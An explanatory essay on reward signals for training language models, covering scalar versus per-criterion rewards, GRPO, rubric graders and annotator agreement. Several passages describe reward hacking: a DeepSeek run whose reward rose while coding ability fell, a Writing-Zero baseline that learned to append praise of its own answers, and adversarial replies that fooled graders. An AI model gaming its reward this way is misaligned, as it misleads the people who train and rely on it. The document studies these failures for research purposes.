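# One Score or Several: Reward Signals That Mix Checkable Criteria with Taste

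## One reward or several: the basic ideas

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model in stages. It first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then usually to imitate example answers, and finally learns from feedback on its own replies. In this last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is the number that the algorithm tries to increase.

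For some tasks, such as arithmetic problems, the reward is easy to write down because a program can compare the answer with the right one. But people usually want several things from a reply at once, and a program can check only some of them, such as the word count or whether code passes a test. Others, such as whether prose is graceful, are matters of taste on which two good editors may disagree. A developer can ask for one overall score, or score the criteria separately and combine the scores later.

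### How feedback changes a model

In one round of training, the algorithm takes a prompt from a training set and has the model write one or more replies, with some randomness so that they differ. Each reply gets a score. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, to get the reply's advantage. It then changes the model's weights slightly to make the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more probable and those of replies with a negative advantage less probable. Many developers also subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from the version they started with.

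*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) fits the main training methods into a single formula, in which one coefficient per token sets the direction and size of the update. The reward affects the model only through that coefficient. If one reply loses half a point for a wrong date and another loses half a point for a cold tone, the algorithm penalizes both equally, other things equal, and the update doesn't record which fault lowered the score. The model can learn to distinguish the two faults only statistically, over many replies.

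In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports a run that scored 16 replies to each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, or more than five million replies in total. No team of people could grade that many during the run, so an automatic grader has to replace them.

### Where the scores come from

One stand-in is a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict how people would score a reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which the contractors ranked. A ranking of four replies yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, r. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model,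 a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them. For the same reason, a response with a reward of 3 is rated better than one with a reward of 2, but isn't necessarily good.

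The formula discards a good deal of information, and the most important loss for a designer is the reason for the choice. A contractor who preferred A for its correct date leaves the same record as one who preferred it for its warmth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further limits. The model cannot represent ties, it gives a reply the same reward whatever the alternatives were, and it requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

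*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of that last assumption. Under Bradley-Terry, the log odds of each preference equal the gap in reward between the two replies, so the gaps around any closed loop of replies, from A to B to C and back to A, must sum to zero. If they do not, no single scalar reward reproduces the comparisons exactly. The sum is generally not zero when people attend to different features in different pairs, such as facts when comparing A with B and tone when comparing B with C. Passing the test does not guarantee quality, because a consistent habit of favouring concise answers or familiar formats also passes, though it may not match what the same people would choose on reflection. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related failure. If most of the preferred replies in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite,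 the reward model may give credit for detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where they are irrelevant.

Automatic checks avoid this problem because they don't predict anyone's opinion. For mathematics, DeepSeek's program compared the final answer with the known one; for code, it ran a set of tests. A second rule rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the required tags, and the two rewards counted equally. The company did not use reward models in this part of the training because it had found them exploitable in long runs. But automatic checks are narrow, and a check on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound derivation.

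Rubrics extend the checking approach to work that no simple program can grade. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a verifier, usually a second language model, checks whether the reply meets each one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the verifier returns a yes or no for every criterion. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. The reward adds up the weights of the desired qualities present and the faults absent, then divides by the total weight, so it falls between 0 and 1. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (November 2026) uses a similar method in which criteria weigh 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by severity, faults subtract, and the result cannot fall below zero. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for several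 production models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, though the documentation is often partial.

A single model's training can draw on more than one of these sources. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek-R1 learned from rule-based checks on reasoning problems, reward models on general requests, and a score for keeping its reasoning in one language.

### GRPO and the advantage formula

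Much of the work on combining rewards assumes one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an additional model to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their average reward instead. For reply i in the group,

advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

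If four replies receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a reply receives that reply's advantage, whether or not the token affected the score.

The advantage is relative, so a mediocre reply gets a positive advantage in a weak group and a negative one in a strong group. If all the replies score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The division also removes scale, so rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 would have produced the same four advantages. Some developers drop the division for reasons like this. The team behind the open model OLMo 3 did so to avoid inflating small differences on questions that are too easy or too hard.

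### Scalar rewards, factored rewards and reward hacking

A scalar reward gives each reply one overall score, with no record of which criteria produced it. A factored reward gives separate scores for separate criteria and keeps them apart at least until a stated rule combines them. Because DeepSeek's language score was a separate term, not part of a single overall score, the company could train a smaller model with and without it. The model increasingly mixed languages when trained without the term. Adding it kept the language consistent, and mathematics scores held steady, but performance on a coding benchmark dropped slightly.

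Criteria fall into three kinds. A checkable criterion can be decided by a program, though a value such as a date may first have to be extracted from the reply. A judged criterion, such as whether a summary contradicts its source, has a right answer but needs a human or model reader to decide it. A taste criterion is a quality on which competent, informed people can disagree without any of them being wrong. Published systems often use fewer categories. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, separates "verifiable" criteria, for which a program checks an extracted value, from "fuzzy" ones, for which a model assigns credit. The fuzzy group can include both judged and taste criteria. Shan and Shao describe a speech system, Step-Audio-R1.5, that comes closer to separating taste from the other two kinds. It uses rubrics for required content and consistency of persona,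 and ordinary preference comparisons for tone and naturalness.

Whatever its form, the reward only approximates what the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the intended quality stays the same or falls. DeepSeek published a graph of one example, in which the reward rose during training against its helpfulness reward model while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. Contest programming is not quite what that reward model was meant to measure, so the graph is stronger evidence of damage to a related ability than of replies becoming less helpful. Because of this problem, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

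Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, hypothesize that such failures come from compression. Any evaluator gives many different replies the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. Optimization then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. This hypothesis gives a reason to score criteria separately, since fewer replies will match on every score, but it doesn't ensure that each separate score is a good one.

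### A running example

Suppose a library wants a model to write short public notices. This example is invented, and so are its numbers. Each notice must carry three correct facts in at most 80 words, which makes four checks. It should also read warmly, a matter of taste that a reader scores from 0 to 1. The model writes four replies to one prompt:

| Reply | Checks passed, out of 4 | Taste, 0 to 1 |
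|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 1.0 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 |

A is correct but a little flat, while C is lovely to read but fails half its checks. Most people would rank D last, but their order for the other three would depend on how they weigh warmth against a missing fact. Real training runs also mix these kinds of criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) scores a research plan by the fraction of rubric items it meets, then subtracts a penalty if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags.

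### Four places where criteria collapse into one number

Factored rewards usually still end up as one number per reply, because the standard algorithms multiply the update by a single advantage. The designer therefore has to choose where to combine the separate scores and by what rule. They can be combined at four points.

The earliest point at which criteria can be combined is when people give their judgement. If the library asks its staff only which of two notices is better, each person weighs warmth against facts privately and reports the result. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) cites earlier research in which annotators struggled to compare overall quality reliably when the texts had different kinds of faults. Ouyang and colleagues did collect separate labels, such as whether a reply satisfied an explicit constraint or made something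 up, but their reward model learned from the comparisons. They also had contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A ranking contains such a priority, so changing it later means collecting new rankings. However, Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that collecting preferences for each criterion requires more data and a separate reward model for each one.

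Criteria can also be collapsed into one score during grading, even when a rubric exists. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two procedures. In explicit aggregation, a judge model decides each criterion independently and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list with its weights and returns a single score. The library could give a judge all four checks plus the request for warmth, get back 0.7, and be unable to tell whether a fact was missing. By the definitions above, that score is a scalar reward, even though the judge used an itemized rubric.

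If the scores are still separate after grading, a rule combines them. This is the most visible of the four points because the developer writes the rule down and can keep the individual scores to inspect. The choice of rule still matters, because a weighted sum lets warmth make up for a missing fact, while a gate that requires the fact does not.

The last point is inside the optimizer, where it is easy to overlook. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, observe that developers with several rewards commonly add them up and pass the total to GRPO. They work through the smallest case, with two replies and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first reply earns nothing, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the second earns one reward or both, because dividing by the spread cancels the difference. Adding the rewards loses information even before that division. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves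 that GRPO cannot distinguish two score patterns with the same total if the other replies in the group stay fixed. For example, a notice that gained a point for warmth and one that gained a point for a correct date would receive identical updates.

Liu and colleagues instead normalize each reward separately within the group and then add the results. In their small example, earning both rewards counts for twice as much as earning one. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) also normalizes first, then combines a primary and an auxiliary reward so that the auxiliary reward cannot lift a reply the primary reward disfavours above one it favours. Both methods produce one advantage per reply. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which works with a model that answers questions about video, also starts with one advantage per reply, computed from seven separately normalized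 reward components. It then spreads that advantage unevenly over the reply, giving more weight to passages that cite evidence and less to filler.

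## Sorting the criteria and choosing a grader for each

A grader that suits one kind of criterion can fail badly on another, so the designer has to sort the criteria before anyone scores a reply. Requirements usually combine several criteria, which the designer should separate before sorting. For example, "a short, accurate, friendly notice" contains at least three.

### A sorting procedure

Each requirement is classified separately. It is checkable if a program could decide whether the reply meets it, using either the reply itself or one value that a model has found in the reply.

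A criterion that no program can check is a judged one if informed people, working separately from the same source material, would converge on an answer. For example, a library notice might give the impression that visitors must book when they need not. Some readers would miss this, but most would concede the point once they were shown the sentence. If readers still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, and none of them has made a mistake, the criterion is a matter of taste.

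For the library, the results might look like this:

| Requirement | Kind | Suitable grader |
|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | Checkable | A word counter |
| Gives the right opening date | Checkable after extraction | A model that finds the date, then a program that compares it |
| Does not imply that visitors must book | Judged | A person or model with the booking policy to hand |
| Reads warmly | Taste | Readers, or a model that predicts their choices, comparing two notices |

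Whether readers converge is an empirical matter, and a designer can measure it by having several people grade the same replies independently.

### Measuring whether readers converge

Raw agreement is misleading because people sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two readers each call 80 of 100 notices warm. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would still match on about 68 notices (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

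κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two readers match on 74 notices, κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.19, which is poor. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For scores on a scale, quadratic weighted kappa counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, published this figure for five attributes of chatbot replies. Their employer, the chipmaker NVIDIA, engaged about 1,000 annotators in the United States through a contractor. At least three people scored each reply from 0 to 4 on every attribute. The table gives weighted kappa at three stages of the project:

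| Attribute | First collection | After better guidelines and quality control | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Correctness has a right answer, yet agreement on it started at only 0.47. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that a criterion is a matter of taste, since the instructions may be unclear. The team clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear, and agreement rose on every attribute. This suggests treating a criterion as taste only if agreement is still low when measured again with rewritten instructions.

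Agreement on verbosity and complexity ended well below agreement on correctness after the same clean-up. This is consistent with the idea that competent people can differ over how much detail is too much, even though a program can count the words. The kappa for coherence is harder to interpret because the average score was 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every reply gets top marks, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if annotators agree quite well.

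The final column also overstates agreement, because the team collected up to five annotations per reply and kept the three that agreed best, which in itself raises kappa. It then removed about 10% of the samples because annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Altogether, the project discarded about half of its annotations.

Whether informed judges would converge depends partly on who counts as informed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from earlier studies in other fields. Annotators checking factual claims reached a kappa of 0.68, but professional fact-checkers reached only 0.38 in one comparison and 0.52 in another. When readers picked the better of two literary excerpts, those with graduate training in writing reached 0.42 and lay readers 0.08. Differences of taste between groups can therefore matter as much as differences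 within them.

The same collection includes a figure of 0.83 for the pooled ratings of ten poets who judged the creativity of poems. Pooling averages out individual differences, so the figure suggests that a similar panel would rank the poems in much the same way, though any two of the poets might still disagree. A designer can therefore sometimes get a stable target for a taste criterion by averaging many readers' ratings, but the target is then the panel's average taste.

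A designer also cannot safely reuse another project's sorting of criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters graded students' written answers against detailed criteria. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine but only 5 of 31 in economics, and agreement on comparable criteria varied from task to task.

### Filtering out disagreement

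Many dataset builders treat disagreement as noise and delete it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the three annotations that agreed best for each sample and excluded the sample if those three still differed by more than two points, because this suggested that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 on which of two replies people preferred overall, across more than 40,000 samples.

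Removing a sample improves the data if annotators disagreed because they overlooked a factual error, but if they saw everything and preferred different styles, it deletes evidence about taste. The reward model is then trained only on questions of taste on which people agreed. NVIDIA asked its annotators to explain each choice in a sentence or two, and reading those explanations for the discarded samples would be one way to tell the two cases apart.

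*CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark for creativity, made similar cuts. It dropped story-writing questions from its annotation because they were very subjective to judge. From another creativity test, it kept only the measures where human annotators reached a kappa of at least 0.4 and the model judge also passed a comparison with human annotators. A cut-off of about 0.4 is a sensible way to decide whether one grader is enough for a criterion, but it doesn't show whether the criterion matters. A criterion that falls below the cut-off may need more readers or a different grading method.

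### Checkable stand-ins for taste

Replacing a taste criterion with one a program can check makes grading cheaper and more consistent, but it can change what is measured. If the library defined a warm notice as one with a greeting and the word "welcome", the program would measure greetings instead of warmth. Training would then produce notices that all open with "Welcome!", whether or not anyone found them warm.

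Criteria that are easy to specify can dominate a total score. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored essays by Korean students and by language models on 16 criteria. The models' essays scored higher overall, and two formal criteria, spelling conventions and appropriate register, supplied 44.7% of their net lead. All 72 ratings of model-written essays gave the maximum for spelling, so the spelling scores could not distinguish one model's essay from another's. Students scored higher on creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and the models' lead would have grown if the designers had dropped these two criteria as too subjective. The students' advantage on them is uncertain, though, because the readers agreed poorly, with a coefficient between 0.09 and 0.19 for a single reader on a scale where 1 is perfect.

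A checkable rule can still be worth having for its own sake. If the library's house style requires a greeting, the designer can make that a separate, named criterion. To test whether the rule also captures warmth, the designer could show readers pairs of notices that both contain a greeting. If the readers still have clear preferences, the rule doesn't capture most of what they care about.

Even a criterion that looks precise may need rewording before a model can apply it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a test for this. The person who wrote the criterion grades a reference reply by hand and checks that the model judge agrees, then edits the reply so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. The second check is needed because a judge that passes everything would agree with the hand grade on any good reply. In one case, the criterion for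 a poem was to "avoid alliteration", and the judge marked down the phrase "his heart". After the criterion was reworded to specify the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, the judge graded both versions of the reply correctly.

### Matching the grader to the criterion

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a grader is given the wrong kind of criterion. It asked graders which of two replies better followed an instruction. It called length, format and required keywords hard constraints, and style and content soft ones.

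| Grader | Accuracy when only hard constraints differ | Accuracy when only soft constraints differ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Reasoning model only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Program for hard, model for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The model did especially badly on keywords and length, which require counting. The program was almost useless on style and content. Splitting the work between them gave the best overall result, though 58.1% is still low for a choice between two replies. Scores can fall below 50%, presumably because a grader that passes or fails both replies has not picked the right one. The soft group mixes judged criteria with taste, so the 48.1% doesn't show which of the two the model graded poorly.

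### Routing each criterion separately

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, published by a Huawei team in May 2026, applies the same division to individual criteria and controls what information each grader receives. Its system, RLR3, trains models to answer questions about images. Frontier models write a rubric for each question, typically with about three criteria, and label each criterion as verifiable or fuzzy. In the grader's training data, 61% of the criteria were verifiable.

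Grading a verifiable criterion takes two steps. Suppose a question asks for the time on a station clock and the right answer is 18:15. A language model, the extractor, copies the time from the reply, and a short program then compares it with 18:15. If the reply gives no definite time, the extractor returns an empty value and the reply scores zero on that criterion. The program library also covers text, mathematical expressions, lists, and points or boxes marked on an image.

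The team insists that the program check a value from the reply, never a judgement by the extractor. Without this rule, a rubric writer could take a complex claim, such as "a man in a red hat is standing to the left of a bicycle", and have the extractor report whether the reply states it correctly. A program could then confirm that the extractor had answered "true". The check would look deterministic, but its result would depend on a language model's judgement. To discourage this, the team shows the rubric writer only the programs that suit the task.

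A language model judges the fuzzy criteria. It receives the question's text, the reply, the criterion and a written reference answer, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The same model is also the extractor.

RLR3 also hides evidence that could let a grader fill in what the reply left out. The extractor isn't given the correct value, because it might copy that instead of the reply's own answer. Neither the judge nor the extractor is given the image, because a grader with access to the clock may work out the time and credit the reply with it. The judge does need the written reference, because it has nothing else to check the reply against. In the library's case, the model that looks for the opening date in a notice should not have the correct date in its prompt.

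### What routing gained

The Huawei team trained the same 30-billion-parameter model in two ways on each of three public collections of questions. One version received a reward only for its final answer, and the other used RLR3. The figures are averages over 15 benchmarks, on which the model scored 73.5 before training:

| Training questions | Final answer only | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
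| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but modest, between 0.8 and 1.7 points, and scores on some individual benchmarks fell. On DeepVision, for example, the score on the mathematics test DynaMath dropped from 80.0 to 76.4. For each method, the team reported scores from the saved version of the model with the best average on these same benchmarks, so both methods' absolute scores are probably a little high.

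The comparison also changes several things at once. RLR3 gives credit for intermediate steps as well as the final answer, rescales scores within each group of replies, and uses a gate that withholds credit when an essential criterion fails. We can't tell from the benchmark results how much of the gain came from routing or from hiding evidence.

A separate audit addresses that more directly. The team took 1,000 ordinary replies, built 1,000 bad ones (250 of each of four types), and counted how often the grader gave undeserved credit. The last four columns are false-positive rates, so lower is better.

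| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary replies | No final answer | Off-topic | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 as designed | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| With the image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| With unlimited exposure, including correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Without the checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

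Accuracy on ordinary replies hardly changes and is slightly higher without the checking program, so a designer who tested the graders only on those replies would have found no reason to prefer one design. The graders differ by a few percentage points on replies that discuss the problem at length without answering it, or that someone has written to fool the grader. Those differences matter because a model in training can find such errors and repeat them.

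One audit question was which part of a power station uses coal and water to make steam, and the correct answer was "boiler". The adversarial reply described the process in detail, mentioned a "main heat exchange vessel", and said that the exact label depended on the diagram. The judge gave it full credit because the description matched what a boiler does. The program gave it zero because the extractor found no name to copy.

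The checking program's comparison is deterministic, but it can be no more reliable than the model that supplies the value. With RLR3 as designed, adversarial replies earned undeserved credit on 21.4% of verifiable criteria and 13.7% of fuzzy ones. These rates don't directly compare programs with judges, because the two groups contain different criteria. The correct grades for ordinary replies also came from a vote among frontier models, so 95% accuracy means agreement with those models and not necessarily with people.

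RLR3 offers little evidence about taste because its rubric writers were instructed to ground every criterion in image facts or logic and to avoid subjective uncertainty. Its fuzzy criteria are therefore mostly judged criteria in the sense used here, such as whether a reply means the same as the reference in different words.

### What "quality" scores measure when the errors are gone

Reward models are the usual tool for grading taste, but high scores on standard tests don't necessarily show that they can judge style. The best ones exceed 90% on RewardBench, where the grader must pick the better of two replies. The worse reply often contains a factual or logical error or is unsafe, so a model could score well by detecting those faults alone.

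*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset built by researchers at ByteDance and the open research community M-A-P. They had 20 language models write replies to creative prompts in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to eulogies and advertisements. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the replies for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven expert annotators trained for eight hours, then scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). The researchers kept a pair of replies only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

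Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% across the two languages, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that current training with human feedback mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors. If that is right, a reward model's "quality" score partly duplicates the designer's other checks. A library that added such a score to its four checks could penalize a wrong date twice and hardly reward warmth.

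The result is probably right in outline but weaker than the headline claim. One of the four models is a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well. Its published English scores also match another model's in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. A third model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, well above chance on 1,200 pairs. The length matching was also loose, since the preferred English replies varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones. Two of three annotators were enough to settle a pair, so a different panel would probably reverse some of the labels, and even an excellent judge could not reach 100%.

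Independent evidence also suggests that relevant training data helps, even without a change in the type of model. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on two sets of Chinese writing preferences at Alibaba. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only about 56% on each of the writing sets. Alibaba's own reward model, trained on 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing, scored 64.7% and 62.8% on the writing sets.

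### Does reasoning help a judge of taste?

*Beyond Correctness* also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. One of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's abstract gives the 81.8% as the result for reasoning reward models in general, but the other two models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the average for all three over both languages is about 65%. Reasoning reward models did better as a group, but much of the advantage comes from one model.

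Fourteen general-purpose language models, acting as judges without special training, averaged 53.9% accuracy, and there was almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. All dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports only 44.7% on the same benchmark for RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons before it scores. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on a wide range of preferences, found the opposite ranking on writing, where a recent reward model that outputs only a number scored 67.7% and one that writes a verdict scored 62.4%. The writing replies averaged 1,454 tokens, and the researchers suspect that surface variation in long texts distracts the models that write verdicts. *LLM Reasoning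 for Subjective Tasks* (2026) likewise found that explicit reasoning often made model judges worse on subjective rubrics from industry, and recommends treating reasoning as a setting to tune.

Given this disagreement, the designer should test candidate judges on the kind of text they will grade. The library could collect pairs of notices that pass all four checks and have similar lengths, ask its readers which they prefer, and see which judge best predicts their choices. If the pairs still contained factual errors, a judge could do well just by finding them.

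### Why graders of taste often compare two replies

A reader scoring a notice for warmth from 0 to 10 has to decide what a 7 means. One reader may rarely go above 6 while another starts at 8, even if they would rank the notices the same way. Asking which of two notices is warmer removes that difference in severity. Comparing them may also draw attention to details that a reader would overlook in a single text.

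But a comparison doesn't show whether either notice is good enough. Checkable criteria don't have this problem, because whether a notice is within 80 words doesn't depend on the other notices. This is a reason to grade taste by comparison and checkable criteria one reply at a time.

Comparing every pair of replies can also take a lot of compute, since 16 replies to a prompt make 120 pairs. Writing-Zero, Alibaba's system for training creative writing, avoids most of these comparisons by picking one reply at random as a reference and comparing the others with it. For each comparison, the judge writes principles for the prompt, then a critique, then a score for each of the two replies. A reply that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. The update uses these values directly, without GRPO's usual step of subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard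 deviation.

When the library's four notices are ranked by warmth alone, A is a useful reference because B and C beat it and D does not. If C, the warmest, is drawn instead, every other notice loses and the model can't learn which of them is better. Writing-Zero discards a prompt when the results are this lopsided, which with 16 replies means that the wins and losses differ by more than about nine.

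The Alibaba team compared Writing-Zero, trained with this method, with a version trained by ordinary GRPO using the team's scalar reward model. Both started from the same base model. The scalar version learned to write long replies and to append praise of how well it had met the request. Its replies had a mean length of 1,872, of which 417 was such praise. The figures for Writing-Zero were 1,292 and 58. On the team's own writing test, Writing-Zero scored 3.84 and the scalar version 2.83.

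Writing-Zero's judge picked the preferred reply 57.5% and 54.8% of the time on the two writing sets, about seven or eight points below the scalar model, so better accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. Perhaps the judge's mistakes were harder to exploit, or comparing each reply with a fresh one from the same group kept wordiness from raising the reward, since the reference grew longer too. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the team changed the judge and the training algorithm together.

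Human readers found a smaller difference. They compared a related comparison-trained model, which had first been trained on example answers, with its scalar-trained counterpart on 166 prompts. They preferred the comparison-trained model on 28 prompts and the scalar-trained one on 18, and rated the two equal on the other 120. A margin of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Combining comparisons with checks

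Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, built the two kinds of grading into one reward. Their system, OpenRS, also comes from Alibaba. For the subjective part, a language model first lists the meaningful differences between a reply and a reference reply from the same group. It then writes weighted criteria that address those differences, and gives each criterion a verdict from −2 (much worse than the reference) to +2 (much better). A program outside the model takes the weighted average of the verdicts. For the checkable part, separate checks on each reply return +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The full reward is

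reward = weighted average of the comparison verdicts + γ × sum of the check results

where γ is a number that the designer chooses.

Suppose notice A is the library's reference. The judge rates C much warmer than A (+2, with a weight of 2) and slightly better paced (+1, with a weight of 1), so C's comparison score is (4 + 1) / 3, or about 1.67. C passes two checks and fails two, which adds nothing. A scores 0 against itself but passes all four checks, which adds 4γ. A therefore beats C only if γ is above about 0.42. Taste and checks can still make up for each other when they are graded separately, but the rate at which they do so is now explicit.

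OpenRS gives better evidence about comparison than Writing-Zero because it also tests a version that scores each reply separately under the same general principles. Across four tests of agreement with known preferences, the version that compares replies averaged 89.4, while the version that scores them separately averaged 86.1. The gap was 6.1 points on a set of Chinese users' preferences and only 0.7 on JudgeBench, which consists largely of hard reasoning problems. This is consistent with comparison helping most where there is no right answer. Writing the criteria after looking for differences between replies also helped, since the average fell to 87.5 without that step.

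The team then trained a model with each kind of reward. Across five public benchmarks, the models averaged 68.4 with a scalar reward model, 69.4 with separate rubric scores and 71.3 with comparisons. Most of the improvement over the scalar model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The results are therefore stronger evidence that comparison works as a training signal than that the trained model writes with better taste.

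Comparing replies introduces its own bias, because the order of the replies can influence the judge. In Writing-Zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as a judge and favoured the first reply about 60% of the time, although the order was balanced. In its benchmark tests, OpenRS judges every pair in both orders and calls the replies equal if the verdicts conflict. The remaining obstacle is compute. Even with a single reference per group, scoring took 45% of the time in each OpenRS training step, more than writing the replies did, and the judge alone occupied 128 GPUs.

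## Asking people for one verdict or several

A library that wants its readers to judge notices A and C can ask which is better, or ask separately about each notice's facts and warmth. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers make this choice in very different ways and often give only partial reasons, or none. Evidence about the choice comes partly from research on language models and partly from older research on grading essays and rating presentations.

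### What an overall verdict leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked people both kinds of question about the same texts. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of paid annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error.

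The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the predicted score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they were too rare for the experiment to show how people weigh them.

The low weight on factual errors could mean that people don't mind them or that they don't notice them. A second experiment points to the latter. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, had annotators mark the errors, and checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many texts contained a factual error, leaving out refusals:

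| Tone requested | According to annotators | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone grew more confident, annotators reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 texts per tone, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is a difference of about two texts. They also knew what they were testing. But the gap between the two columns is too wide for either problem to explain easily.

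These annotators answered a direct question about factual accuracy, with instructions to look things up, and still missed most of the errors. Asking a separate question therefore doesn't fix the problem if the annotator has to do the research. The library would do better to give its readers the correct dates, or to have a program check the dates.

Overall scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). People may like confident prose, or better answers may sound more confident. If the first explanation is even partly right, a reward model trained on such scores will reward confidence.

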